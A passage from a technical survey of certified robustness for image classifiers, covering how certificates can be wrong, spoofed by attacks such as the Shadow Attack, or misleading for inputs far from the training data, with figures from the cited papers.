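None of the unchanged images met this criterion. Tramèr and colleagues then tested an existing network, with a certified accuracy of 87% at radius 0.4, on the examples. Its labels matched the human labels on 60% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones, the latter being close to chance for ten classes. These rates nearly equal the 63% and 12% of cases in which the attack had failed to change the human label, as one would expect of a network that provably cannot change its answer.

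The result also affects how to read newer figures, such as the 94% certified accuracy of Melis and colleagues on MNIST at radius 0.3. If the 21% success rate of the automated attack is typical of the test set, at least 15% of the images have a certificate even though the certified region contains an image of another class. The estimate is rough because it comes from only 100 images, but it means certified accuracy counts as successes some images whose certificates guarantee an error elsewhere in the region.

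Training for robustness makes the problem worse, because it penalises every change of prediction within the ball, including correct ones. Tramèr and colleagues found that even networks trained to resist changes smaller than 0.1 were more vulnerable to invariance examples than undefended networks. They blame "overly robust" features, which predict the label well in the dataset and survive small changes but are not what people use to define the class. They suggest that training on additional altered images may help.

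Colour photographs are not close to this limit yet. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at an ℓ2 distance of 19, and a hermit crab with a strawberry at a distance of 22. Certificates for ImageNet typically have a radius of 1 or less. Smaller perturbations could probably change the class too, but the usual complaint is still that the certified region is too small.

### False certificates

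A verifier is sound if it never certifies a ball that contains a counterexample, meaning an input with a different prediction. Most methods are sound if the arithmetic is exact and the program has no bugs.

Most networks run on 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. In this format, 16,777,216 + 1 rounds back to 16,777,216. Starting from 16,777,216, adding 1 and then subtracting 16,777,216 therefore gives 0, but subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. A graphics processor may add the terms of a weighted sum in a different order from the verifier, so the network in use can compute a slightly different function from the one covered by the proof.

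With ordinary weights, the rounding difference is tiny and can only affect inputs very close to a decision boundary. But a malicious developer could build in large weights that cancel, so that a unit outputs 0 when computed in the verifier's order and 1 when computed in the order used in operation, and let that unit control the prediction. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic would not rule this out. A safer verifier would require the predicted class to lead by more than the largest possible rounding error, not just by more than zero.

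Rounding also makes it hard to judge whether a counterexample is real. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP, an annual competition for verification tools, accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by up to a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues point out that this effectively enlarges the region, so one tool could correctly prove the original property while another produced an accepted counterexample to it. In 2026 the organisers required the input to lie exactly within the region and ran the network themselves in a fixed software environment. If the output then missed the required condition by no more than $10^{-4}$, the tool kept its points, but its counterexample could not overturn another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this run also involves rounding, so borderline verdicts still depend on the implementation.

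Bugs in verifiers can stay hidden for a long time because nobody knows the right answers to the hardest problems. If only one verifier reports a proof and no tool finds a counterexample, that verifier may be better than the others or may have a bug. In the 2023 competition, the verifier Marabou reported a proof for every instance of a benchmark on vision transformers, a type of image network. No participant could find a counterexample, but the proofs later turned out to be unsound.

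In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to have counterexamples at known locations. They generated random inputs, randomly assigned each to one of two classes, and picked a point near the edge of the ball around each of ten inputs per network. One part of the training loss rewarded the network for misclassifying these points, but only by a small margin, because a large one would make them easy to find. The other part was ordinary adversarial training, which made the network resist attacks everywhere else. These aims conflicted, and the network tended to become vulnerable to old attacks again as it trained on new ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained it on the last 300 perturbations for each input instead of only the latest.

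Zhou and colleagues kept a counterexample only if strong attacks failed to find it, including one with 1,000 random starts of 5,000 steps each. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks. In the two networks they examined more closely, the average hidden counterexample lay within 0.001 of a correctly classified input, in balls of radius 0.2 and 0.5. These are extreme cases of an isolated error in a region that the network otherwise classifies correctly.

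Three of the four verifiers they tested made false claims:

| Verifier | Type of network | False proofs | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Average pooling | 7 to 10 of 20 | Bug in a shared library, since fixed |
| NeuralSAT | Average pooling | 4 to 10 of 20 | The same bug |
| Marabou, 2023 version | Tanh activation | 10 of 18 | Unknown |
| Marabou, 2023 version | Vision transformer | 19 of 20 | Unknown |

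The ranges reflect two ways of splitting the problem into smaller cases. An average-pooling layer replaces each small window of values with its average. The shared library was written for windows that move by their own width, and it computed wrong bounds without warning when windows overlapped or left gaps. Marabou's developers suspect a problem in how it interacts with an external optimisation program. The 2024 version of Marabou and the fourth verifier, PyRAT, produced no false claims, but neither supports the vision transformers in the benchmark.

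VNN-COMP then adopted the benchmark. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes a version in which every instance has a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably means that the verifier has a bug. A year later, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances in the main part of the competition and received one penalty, which came from this benchmark. NeuralSAT solved 2,637 instances and received 94 penalties. Tools were also penalised for claiming a counterexample without supplying a valid one, so the penalty totals are not counts of false certificates. The organisers hope eventually to require each tool to output a proof that an independent program can check.

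False proofs therefore seem rare in the best current tools, at least on problems where other tools or hidden counterexamples can expose them. A false proof is more serious than an unnatural image or a change of class because it invalidates the guarantee.

### Regions drawn from data

If the norm ball fits the data badly, one can choose a different region. In *DeepSafe*, Gopinath, Katz and colleagues (2017) derive regions from labelled inputs with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a given number of clusters around their averages. They start with as many clusters as classes and keep splitting any cluster that contains more than one class. Each finished cluster defines a ball around its centre. The ball's radius is the average distance of the cluster's members from the centre, rather than the largest, because inputs at a cluster's sparse edge are more likely to belong to another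 class.

The method assumes that every input within this radius has the same true class as the cluster's members. An exact solver then checks each rival class separately. Ruling out only some of them may still be useful. For a traffic light, it may be enough to prove that the network never mistakes green for red, even if it sometimes mistakes green for yellow.

Gopinath and colleagues tried this on a network for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The network has five inputs, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the speeds of both, and chooses among five instructions. They grouped about 2.7 million labelled inputs into clusters, 7,100 of which had more than one member. The solver had up to 12 hours for each of the 40 densest clusters, and it proved 18 safe and found counterexamples in 6.

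The network's developers then said that a plausible counterexample should have the same relative heading and the same two speeds as nearby inputs that the network classifies correctly. Gopinath and colleagues repeated the search on two slices through each of the 6 clusters, fixing these three values at the centre's values in one slice and at the cluster's most common values in the other. They found counterexamples in 4 clusters and none in the other 2. The developers accepted these counterexamples as genuine but minor errors near the border between two instructions. So some of the original counterexamples were artefacts of the region's shape, but two slices cover too little of a cluster to show that it contains no plausible counterexample.

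The proofs also cover a smaller region than the clusters do. Gopinath and colleagues formed the ACAS Xu clusters with the ℓ2 norm, which the solver could not handle. They therefore checked an ℓ1 ball of the same radius, which limits the sum of the absolute changes to the inputs. In five dimensions, the ℓ1 ball has only about 5% of the volume of the ℓ2 ball.

The method did much worse on MNIST. The solver found counterexamples in each of the ten densest clusters, and in the two densest it could rule out only one of the nine wrong digits. But this network had no special training for robustness, and the result is from 2017.

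A DeepSafe guarantee holds for any input in a verified cluster, however unusual. Most outliers will not lie in one, because the method draws its regions where data are dense and discards thinly populated clusters. On MNIST, 3,029 of the 60,000 training images were in clusters of their own, so the method gives no guarantee for many inputs even in the training set. Gopinath and colleagues also warn that unrepresentative data can lead the network and the cluster to agree on the wrong class, which would bring back the problem of true classes changing within a region.

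### Guarantees that allow some failures

One can also keep the norm ball and accept a small probability of failure. Suppose that every input value varies independently between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ around its original value, with an average change of zero. For the linear score above, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for sums of independent variables, gives

$$P(\text{prediction changes}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{m^2}{2\epsilon^2 \sum_i w_i^2}\right),$$

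where $m$ is the lead at the original input. For a network, a verifier can apply the same inequality to a linear lower bound on the lead that holds throughout the ball.

For 3,072 equal weights, a certificate with a failure probability of one in a million requires a lead of about $5.3\,\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$, while an ordinary certificate requires $55.4\,\epsilon\sqrt{\sum_i w_i^2}$. At the same lead, the first certificate's radius can therefore be more than ten times as large.

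All of this gain comes from the assumption that the values vary independently, and the simplest outliers violate it. A cloud, for example, darkens neighbouring pixels together. If all the weights in the example are positive, an even darkening by $\epsilon$ is the worst pattern. The network may then misclassify a slightly darkened photograph even though the calculated risk is below one in a million. An attacker can also choose the worst pattern deliberately. Randomized smoothing also uses noise but does not have this weakness, because the system adds the noise itself and the certificate covers every input within the radius.

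Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, make assumptions about the source of the original images instead. Their aim is to avoid the cost of smoothing, which takes 2,000 runs of the network per image in their experiments. They replace its certificate with a cheap proxy, which approves a prediction if the network's confidence on a single noisy copy exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. To set the threshold, they run the full certificate on $n$ unlabelled calibration images and choose the lowest $\lambda$ that satisfies

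$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(1 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i(\lambda)\,(1-c_i)\right) \le \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 if smoothing certifies image $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $a_i(\lambda)$ is 1 if the proxy approves it and 0 otherwise. The left side estimates how often the proxy approves an uncertified image. The right side is the permitted failure rate $\alpha$, lowered to allow for an attack of size $r$. For $\alpha = 5\%$, $\sigma = 0.5$ and $r = 0.14$ it is 2.7%, so with 500 calibration images the proxy may approve at most 12 uncertified ones. At $r = 0.75$ the right side is 0.08%, but the left side is at least 1/501, or 0.2%, so the condition cannot hold. Zargarbashi and colleagues reach that radius only with a variant that draws thousands of noisy copies of each calibration image.

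On ImageNet at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, smoothing certified 70% of images and the proxy approved 56%. Certified accuracy was 56.1% for smoothing and 48.5% for the proxy. The proxy needed 51 runs of the network per image, 50 of them to determine the prediction. At radius 0.5, smoothing certified 55% of images and the proxy approved 29%.

The guarantee is that false approvals, where an attack changes the prediction but the proxy still approves the input, make up at most 5% of all inputs on average. The rate among approved inputs can be higher. Up to 9% of approvals could be false when the proxy approves 56% of inputs, and up to 17% when it approves 29%. The measured rates were lower, at 2.3% and 0.3% of all inputs. Zargarbashi and colleagues add that the failure rate can exceed 5% for particular classes.

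The attacker may alter an image within the ball, but the bound holds only if the original image comes from the same source as the calibration images. If 2% of the originals come from a different source, the proxy could wrongly approve all of them, which would raise the bound from 5% to 6.9%. Zargarbashi and colleagues recommend recalibrating on recent inputs when the source changes, which helps with a gradual shift but not with a single strange image. Even a valid bound only limits approvals of predictions that an attack has changed. If a digit classifier assigns a photograph of a shoe to class 7 everywhere in the ball, the proxy's approval does not count as a failure.

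## Large perturbations that leave an image's meaning unchanged

An attacker who cannot change a prediction inside the certified region can search outside it for an image that a person would still recognise. Many such images exist because a norm adds up the changes to individual pixel values, while people mostly notice differences between neighbouring pixels.

### Why visibility and norm come apart

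Raising all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.05, or about 13 of the 255 brightness steps, makes the picture faintly brighter. The ℓ2 norm of this change is $0.05\sqrt{3072}$, or about 2.8. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) reports a mean certified radius of 0.30 on unmodified CIFAR-10 images for randomized smoothing with $\sigma = 0.25$, so the change is about nine times the mean radius. With 100,000 noisy copies of an image, the largest radius that smoothing can certify at this noise level is about $3.8\sigma$, or 0.95, which is still well below 2.8.

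Other changes of similar size are much easier to see. Turning three black pixels white has an ℓ2 norm of 3. A checkerboard pattern that raises every other pixel by 0.05 and lowers the rest by 0.05 has the same norm as the even brightening, but it adds a visible texture because the changes to neighboring pixels differ by 0.1. A certificate that used an ℓ2 ball to cover the brightening would also have to cover the checkerboard and every other pattern of that size.

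### The Shadow Attack

Ghiasi and colleagues built an attack on this mismatch. A standard attack searches for the most damaging change $\delta$ whose norm stays below a limit. Their Shadow Attack has no such limit and instead penalises changes that people would notice:

$$\max_{\bar y \neq y,\ \delta} \; -L(x+\delta, \bar y) - \lambda_c\, C(\delta) - \lambda_{tv}\, TV(\delta) - \lambda_s\, D(\delta).$$

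Here $y$ is the true class and $\bar y$ is a wrong class. The loss $L$ is small when the classifier assigns the altered image to $\bar y$ with a strong certificate. The attacker tries the wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result.

$TV$ is the total variation of the change, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. It is large for the checkerboard and zero for the even brightening, so penalising $TV$ alone would allow any overall shift in brightness or colour. $C$ prevents this by penalising the average change in each colour channel. $D$ penalises changes that differ between red, green and blue, which would tint the image. Together, the three terms favour soft lightening and darkening, much like a shadow. In a stricter version of the attack, all three channels receive the same change, so $D$ is always zero.

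Against smoothing, $L$ is the average classification loss over many noisy copies of the altered image. Lowering it makes the base classifier assign more of the copies to the same wrong class, and a larger majority gives a larger certified radius. The smoothed classifier abstains when the majority is too small. On images where it did not abstain, the attack always found a misclassified version, and the stricter version succeeded on 98.5%. Ghiasi and colleagues then compared the certified radii:

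| Dataset | $\sigma$ | Mean radius, natural images | Mean radius, attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had larger radii than the natural ones at every noise level. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the radius was 0.47 for natural images and 0.65 for attacked ones. By the smoothing formula for two classes, these radii mean that about 83% and 90% of the noisy copies, respectively, received the majority class. The classifier was therefore typically more consistent in misclassifying an attacked image than in classifying a natural one.

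The ImageNet results are weaker. Ghiasi and colleagues write that their adversarial examples have larger radii on average across the models and noise levels, but in their table the average radius of the attacked images is nearly 40% smaller than that of the natural images at $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\sigma = 1$, and practically equal at $\sigma = 0.25$. This may be because they tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes, to save computing time, and a fuller search might have found larger radii. The radius therefore carried some information about the attack in two of the three ImageNet settings, which matters to anyone who wants to filter inputs by radius.

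Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked a smoothed CIFAR-10 classifier that its developers had trained on adversarial examples. At $\sigma = 0.5$, this training raised the mean radius of natural images from 0.47 to 0.60, but attacked images still had a larger mean radius, 0.65.

### Spoofing interval-based certificates

The attack also works against certificates for the ℓ∞ norm. CROWN-IBP, a certified training method based on interval bound propagation, was among the best methods for CIFAR-10 in 2020. To attack networks trained with it, Ghiasi and colleagues replaced the loss $L$ with the term that CROWN-IBP minimises during training to obtain tight bounds. The search then favours images whose proven bounds rule out every class except the wrong one. The attack's failure rate was roughly 50% higher when they used an ordinary classification loss instead, so it is easier to cause a mistake than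 to get that mistake certified.

They report the results as error rates. For natural images, an error is a wrong prediction or a missing certificate. For attacked images, it is a correct prediction or a missing certificate, so a low rate means a successful attack. Subtracting the average rates from 100% gives the share of images with a certificate for the right class before the attack and for a wrong class after it:

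| ℓ∞ radius | Networks | Natural images, correct and certified | Attacked images, wrong and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 9 small | 42% | 46% |
| 2/255 | 8 large | 46% | 50% |
| 8/255 | 9 small | 28% | 33% |
| 8/255 | 8 large | 29% | 33% |

On average, then, these networks certified more wrong predictions under attack than correct predictions without one. But at least one small network at 2/255 certified fewer attacked images than natural ones, since the attack's highest error rate in that group was 66% and no natural error rate exceeded 61%.

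For radius 2/255, the paper's text gives the share of adversarial examples with a certificate as roughly 15%, but the table implies 46% to 50%. Ghiasi and colleagues do not explain the difference. Even at 15%, about one attacked image in seven would have a valid proof attached to a wrong answer.

### What a spoofed certificate proves

None of these certificates was false. Suppose a network has a certificate of radius $R$ for the original image $x$ and another of radius $R'$ for the attacked image $x'$, in the same norm but for a different class. No image can belong to both certified regions, because the network would have to assign it two classes. It follows that

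$$\|x - x'\| \ge R + R'.$$

In one of the ImageNet examples, the original image had a certified radius of 0.13 and the attacked version 0.24, so the two images must be at least 0.37 apart. A strong spoofed certificate therefore requires a large change, and the attack depends on making that change hard to see. The certificate correctly implies that no image within 0.24 of $x'$ has a different prediction, but the attacker made a larger change than that.

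So a certificate is not evidence of a correct label when an attacker may have chosen the input. Ghiasi and colleagues draw the same conclusion and say that the attack does not invalidate the certificates. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) presents the Shadow Attack as a way to "break" certified defences, a word that also appears in the original paper's title. The word is fair if "defence" means a system that accepts any prediction with a large radius, but wrong if it means the guarantee of resisting every change within the radius, because the attack never tested that guarantee.

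*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler et al., 2025) describes a real break in an existing program for certifying Lipschitz networks. The program approved any input whose class scores were all equal, although no radius is safe for such an input because a tiny change can decide the prediction. Tobler et al. confirmed that someone who knows the network's weights can search for inputs that score zero for every class, and that the program certifies these inputs at any radius. They found such inputs for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a dataset of clothing images. A correct program would refuse these certificates but would still issue the ones that the Shadow Attack obtains.

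The evidence that people overlook the Shadow Attack's changes is weaker than the evidence about radii. Ghiasi and colleagues support it with example pictures in which the shading looks natural, whereas Tramèr and colleagues asked people to label their altered digits. The success rates were also measured on networks from 2019. But certificates for newer networks can also be spoofed, because a certificate applies to whatever class the network predicts, even if the prediction is wrong.

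### Certificates as information for attackers

An attacker can also use certificates to find smaller changes. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that computes the current image's certificate at each step and jumps beyond the certified region.

Once the attack has found a misclassified image, the certificate for the wrong class guarantees that the prediction stays wrong throughout a ball around that image. The attacker can therefore move the image back towards the original by almost the ball's whole radius without testing the points in between. The attacker repeats this until the steps become too small to matter. Cullen, Liu and colleagues report that their method produced the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the change by more than 10%.

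They count an attack on a smoothed classifier as successful only if the final image is itself certified, because a radius of zero might prompt somebody to inspect the input. Their attack therefore also produces spoofed certificates, though it aims for a small change to the image rather than a large radius. The attack doesn't invalidate the original image's certificate.

Keeping the radius secret isn't enough to protect a smoothed network, because anyone who knows $\sigma$ and the share of noisy copies assigned to each class can calculate it. Cullen, Liu and colleagues therefore recommend that operators release only the predicted class. They also found that even a rough estimate of $\sigma$ helps an attacker. An attacker could also train a substitute for the network, though this takes more resources.

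The warning also appears in some guidance on managing AI risks. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) lists robustness certificates as an experimental safety measure and attackers' exploitation of them as a source of risk. It also describes certification as covering only changes to pixel values within an ℓp norm, which was out of date because certificates for rotations had existed for five years.

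### Regions in which every image is adversarial

Certification tools can also prove that an attack works everywhere in a region. In *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples*, Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues (2022) give that name to a large connected region if a verifier proves that the network assigns every image in it to the same wrong class.

Their method, PARADE, first runs an ordinary attack many times around a test image and draws a box around the misclassified images it finds. The box usually also contains some correctly classified images, so the verifier fails to prove that the whole box is adversarial. The failed proof still yields a linear lower bound on the wrong class's lead, which PARADE uses to choose which sides of the box to move inwards before trying the proof again. PARADE can fix a few pixels at a single value and leave the others a wide range, which preserves far more of the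 box than moving every side by the same amount.

Dimitrov and colleagues tried this on five networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, using the first 100 test images for each. The ordinary attack succeeded for 194 pairs of an image and a wrong class. PARADE found a proven region of more than 1,000 images for all but one of these pairs, while shrinking every side equally failed to do so for 53. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, the median region contained $10^{573}$ images, a tiny part of the ball in which the attack searched. That ball had a radius of 0.008, or about two brightness steps, so each value had five possible settings and the ball contained about $10^{2147}$ images.

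Dimitrov and colleagues also used the centres of these regions to attack smoothed classifiers. They measured an attack's strength by the radius of the spoofed certificate, which is the radius certified for the wrong class. On average, the centres had radii two to six times as large as those of the individual adversarial examples from which PARADE had built the regions. The experiment excluded images that needed a change more than a third larger than the original's certified radius, so the changes, unlike the Shadow Attack's, did not go far beyond that radius.

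Random sampling can miss parts of such regions where few or no points are adversarial. An earlier method accepts a region if at least 90% of randomly sampled points in it are adversarial. For one MNIST network, it produced 24 regions where 95.5% of samples were adversarial on average. Dimitrov and colleagues then sampled the corner of each region closest to the original image. Fewer than half of the samples were adversarial in 14 of the corners, and none were in 9 of those. Proving that every point in a region is adversarial rules out such gaps, but in 2022 the available verifiers could not handle ImageNet networks.

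### Certificates for brightness and rotation

If a norm ball includes too many unnatural images and too few natural ones, one can certify robustness to a transformation instead. The certified region then consists of all the images that the transformation can produce from $x$ with parameters within stated limits.

An even brightening has only one parameter, the amount $\beta$. A unit in the first layer with weights $w_i$ and bias $b$ receives

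$$\sum_i w_i(x_i + \beta) + b = \Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big) + \beta \sum_i w_i,$$

as long as no pixel reaches pure black or white. If $\beta$ varies between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$, this sum changes by at most $\epsilon\,|\sum_i w_i|$. In an ℓ∞ ball of the same radius it can change by $\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|$. For a unit that detects edges, the positive and negative weights nearly cancel, so brightening hardly affects it, while the worst pattern in the ball affects it strongly. An engineer can add a layer in front of the network that turns $\beta$ into an image and give the extended network to an ordinary verifier. An early tool, Semantify-NN, works in this way for rotation, translation and colour shifts, as *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) explains.

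Rotation is harder because pixel values don't change in proportion to the angle. To find the value of a pixel in the rotated image, the computer looks up where that point was in the original, usually between four pixels, and takes a weighted average of them. As the angle grows, the point may cross several edges, and its value rises and falls. A method from 2019 called DeepG therefore encloses the value $p(\theta)$ of each pixel between two straight lines,

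$$\underline{a}\,\theta + \underline{b} \;\le\; p(\theta) \;\le\; \overline{a}\,\theta + \overline{b},$$

which a verifier can carry through the network.

DeepG finds the lower line by computing the pixel's value at sample angles and fitting the best line that stays below all those values. The pixel's value may still dip below the line between samples, so DeepG bounds how quickly the gap between them can change with the angle and lowers the line to allow for the worst case. Suppose the gap changes by at most 0.2 per degree, and DeepG checks it at the midpoints of 250 equal pieces of a one-degree interval. Every angle is then within 0.002 degrees of a checked one, so lowering the line by an extra 0.0004 is enough.

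*Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2026) replaces the slow iterative parts of this calculation with formulas that a graphics processor can apply to all pixels at once. The resulting method, Super-DeepG, divides the range of angles into small intervals and certifies an image only if the proof succeeds on every interval. Of the first 100 MNIST test images, it certified all 98 that the network classified correctly, for every rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction. This took 0.4 seconds per image, compared with 211 seconds for DeepG. On CIFAR-10, the network classified 74% of the images correctly, and Super-DeepG certified 65% for rotations of up to 10 degrees.

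These shares are high for certificates, given how far a rotation moves an image in any norm. All the rotated copies of an image lie on a single curve, so the verifier has far less to check than in a ball with thousands of dimensions. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, Super-DeepG certified only 18% of images for rotations of up to 5 degrees, on a network without special training for rotations. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, who work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to use the method for detecting runways during landing, which will require extending it from classifying images to locating objects in them.

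### Certificates for camera movement and blur

Turning a picture in its own plane does not reproduce the change of perspective when a camera moves. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, cover this case for flat objects such as traffic signs and road markings. Two views of the same plane are related by a homography, a mapping that takes straight lines to straight lines. Its matrix is

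$$H = K\left(R - \tfrac{1}{d}\,t\,n^{\top}\right)K^{-1},$$

where $K$ describes the camera, $R$ is its rotation, $t$ its movement, and $n$ and $d$ give the direction and distance of the plane. To find a pixel's new position, one applies the matrix and divides by the depth of the point. This division makes nearby parts of the sign look larger than distant ones, and no combination of rotation, scaling and shearing can reproduce it.

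Fitting lines to pixel values and then correcting them also works here, but Durand and colleagues had to derive new limits on how quickly the values can change, because dividing by a depth near zero can make them jump. In one example, they turn the camera by up to 10 degrees in front of a traffic sign, and a single pixel goes from black to white and then to grey. They report that networks from the VNN-COMP benchmarks had systematic weaknesses to such movements, and that a runway visibility classifier also had vulnerabilities.

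The guarantee assumes that the object is flat, that nothing blocks the view as the camera moves, and that the engineer knows the lens distortion. If the camera turns without changing position, the mapping is exact even for scenes that are not flat. A certificate for a stop sign therefore requires weaker assumptions to cover a camera shaking on its mount than to cover a camera on a car driving past.

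Some changes have no formula that a verifier can process. In *veriFIRE* (2026), an industrial case study on a wildfire detector, the manufacturer supplied a mathematical model of the sensor's blur, but the verifier did not support its operations. The engineers therefore trained a second network to imitate the model. This network takes four numbers (two for the target's position, one for blur and one for brightness) and generates a patch of 5 × 5 pixels. Fixed connections place the patch on a background image, which then enters the detector. The proof covers only the imitation. *veriFIRE* argues that the difference between the imitation and the manufacturer's model is negligible compared with the sensor's noise, which is plausible but is based on measurement and is not part of the proof.

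*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies similar checks to driving networks. It uses the verifier α,β-CROWN to bound the networks' outputs for brightness between 50% and 150% of the original and for vertical motion blur. Each check takes under a second.

### Certificates for colour and meaning

Smoothing can also provide guarantees for colour changes. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) certifies the average accuracy over a whole set of images after a shift in hue, saturation or brightness, rather than the prediction for a single image. The guaranteed accuracy depends on the size of the shift for saturation and brightness, but not for hue. Hue is an angle on a colour wheel, so if smoothing rotates an image's hues by a random angle from the whole circle, the mix of noisy copies is the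 same whatever hue shift came before. However, the classifier can then no longer use hue to tell classes apart.

Changes of style, shape or background are harder to express with a few parameters. Earlier methods trained a generative model for each kind of change, which required suitable training images, and certified robustness to movements in that model's internal space. *Semantic Robustness Certification for Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Montague and colleagues, 2026) describes the change in words instead. Its method applies to models such as CLIP, which convert images and texts into vectors of length 1, called embeddings. These models assign an image to the class whose text has the most similar embedding.

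Two texts define a change, for example "a photo of a gyoza" and "a photo of triangular gyoza". Their vectors span a plane. Yang and colleagues split the image's vector into a part of length $r$ in this plane and a remainder $z_\perp$ at right angles to it. They then rotate the first part towards the second text and leave the remainder fixed. With $e_1$ and $e_2$ as perpendicular directions in the plane, the vector at angle $\varphi$ is

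$$\gamma(\varphi) = r(\cos\varphi\, e_1 + \sin\varphi\, e_2) + z_\perp.$$

Along this path, the lead of one class over another has the form $A\cos\varphi + B\sin\varphi + C$. Setting a lead to zero and solving for $\varphi$ gives the exact points where the prediction changes. One picture of a gyoza keeps its class until the shape is 0.77 of the way to triangular, when the model switches to samosa. Moving the same picture towards "on a plate" never changes the prediction.

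The calculation is exact for vectors, but it applies to a photograph of a triangular gyoza only if the photograph's vector lies on the path. Yang and colleagues therefore also derive a certificate that covers vectors within a distance $\delta$ of the path. It requires each lead to exceed $\delta$ times the distance between the two class vectors. They let the user choose $\delta$, because estimating it for real images would require additional labelled data.

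Yang and colleagues tested how well the paths match real changes. Using sequences of images that gradually change in one respect, they compared the share of the range over which the prediction stays the same with the certified share. For generated pictures of pets that change colour, the average difference was 6.9 percentage points, compared with 12.6 for a simpler method that draws a straight line between two images. For photographs of aircraft from different viewpoints, it was 26.8 points, so a certificate there is a poor guide to how the network handles actual photographs. Some of the perfect scores are also weak evidence, as they acknowledge, because the prediction never changed along the real sequence.

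Larger certified regions of this kind do not necessarily mean a better classifier. *Interpretable but Fragile* (2026) applies smoothing to networks that detect concepts people can name and use them to choose a class. Randomly switching these concepts on and off certifies how many can be wrong without changing the prediction. More frequent switching sometimes raised this number but lowered accuracy. If every concept is switched with a probability of one half, the noisy copies contain no information about the image, so the smoothed classifier gives every image the same class with an unlimited certified radius.

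Certificates for transformations suit outliers with a known physical cause, such as a tilted camera or a change in the light. They protect much less against an attacker, who can pick a change outside the certified family. The Shadow Attack can alter every pixel by a different amount as long as the change varies smoothly across the image, so certificates for rotation or uniform brightening do not cover it.

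An attacker can also spoof these certificates. Dimitrov and colleagues used DeepG to search for regions of combined rotation, scaling and shearing in which a small CIFAR-10 network is always wrong. Their attack had succeeded on 29 pairs of an image and a wrong class, and they found such a region for each pair. For any of these regions, DeepG gives a valid proof that the network's answer will not change, even though that answer is wrong.

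## Inputs far from the training data

Some inputs receive an unwarranted certificate even though no attacker has tried to spoof one. Multiplying every value of an input by a large enough number almost always makes a ReLU network assign it to some class with near certainty, and a verifier can then prove that the prediction is stable over a very large ball around the scaled input. This follows from the network's geometry and does not depend on what the input shows.

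### Why confidence grows along a ray

A ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear on each one, because the same units are active throughout the region. Each region has flat sides and is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used these facts to prove, as a lemma, that every ray eventually enters a region that it never leaves. A ray here is the set of points $\alpha x$ for a fixed input $x$ and a growing factor $\alpha$. It cannot return to a region it has left, because the regions are convex and the points in between would have to belong to that region too. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray crosses between them only finitely many times and then remains in the last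 one it enters.

In that last region the scores are $f(z) = Vz + a$, where $V$ is a matrix with one row $v_k$ per class and $a$ is a list of constants. The lead of class $k$ over class $t$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x) - f_t(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\langle v_k - v_t,\, x\rangle + a_k - a_t.$$

Once $\alpha$ is large enough, the network predicts the class with the largest product $\langle v_k, x\rangle$. That class's lead over the others then grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so the network's confidence in it tends to 100%.

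This conclusion holds for almost every $x$. It can fail in directions where two classes tie for the largest product, and in regions where two classes have identical rows in $V$. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine identical rows in a normally trained network unless its output is constant.

Dividing all scores by a constant after training, a common way to lower a network's confidence, slows the growth of the top score's lead but does not stop it. A rule that rejects low-confidence inputs accepts inputs far from the training data because the network's confidence on them is so high.

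### From high confidence to a large certificate

Franco and colleagues extended this result to certificates. Their theorem states that for almost any $x$ there is a factor $\alpha$ at which the predicted class leads every rival throughout the region around $\alpha x$ that one wants to certify, provided that this region lies inside a single linear region. For an ℓ∞ ball of radius $\epsilon$, the proof can go as follows:

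1. Follow the ray into its last linear region and let $k$ be the class with the largest $\langle v_k, x\rangle$.
2. Write any point of the ball as $\alpha x + \delta$, where each value of $\delta$ lies between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. The lead over class $t$ at this point is the lead at $\alpha x$ plus $\langle v_k - v_t, \delta\rangle$.
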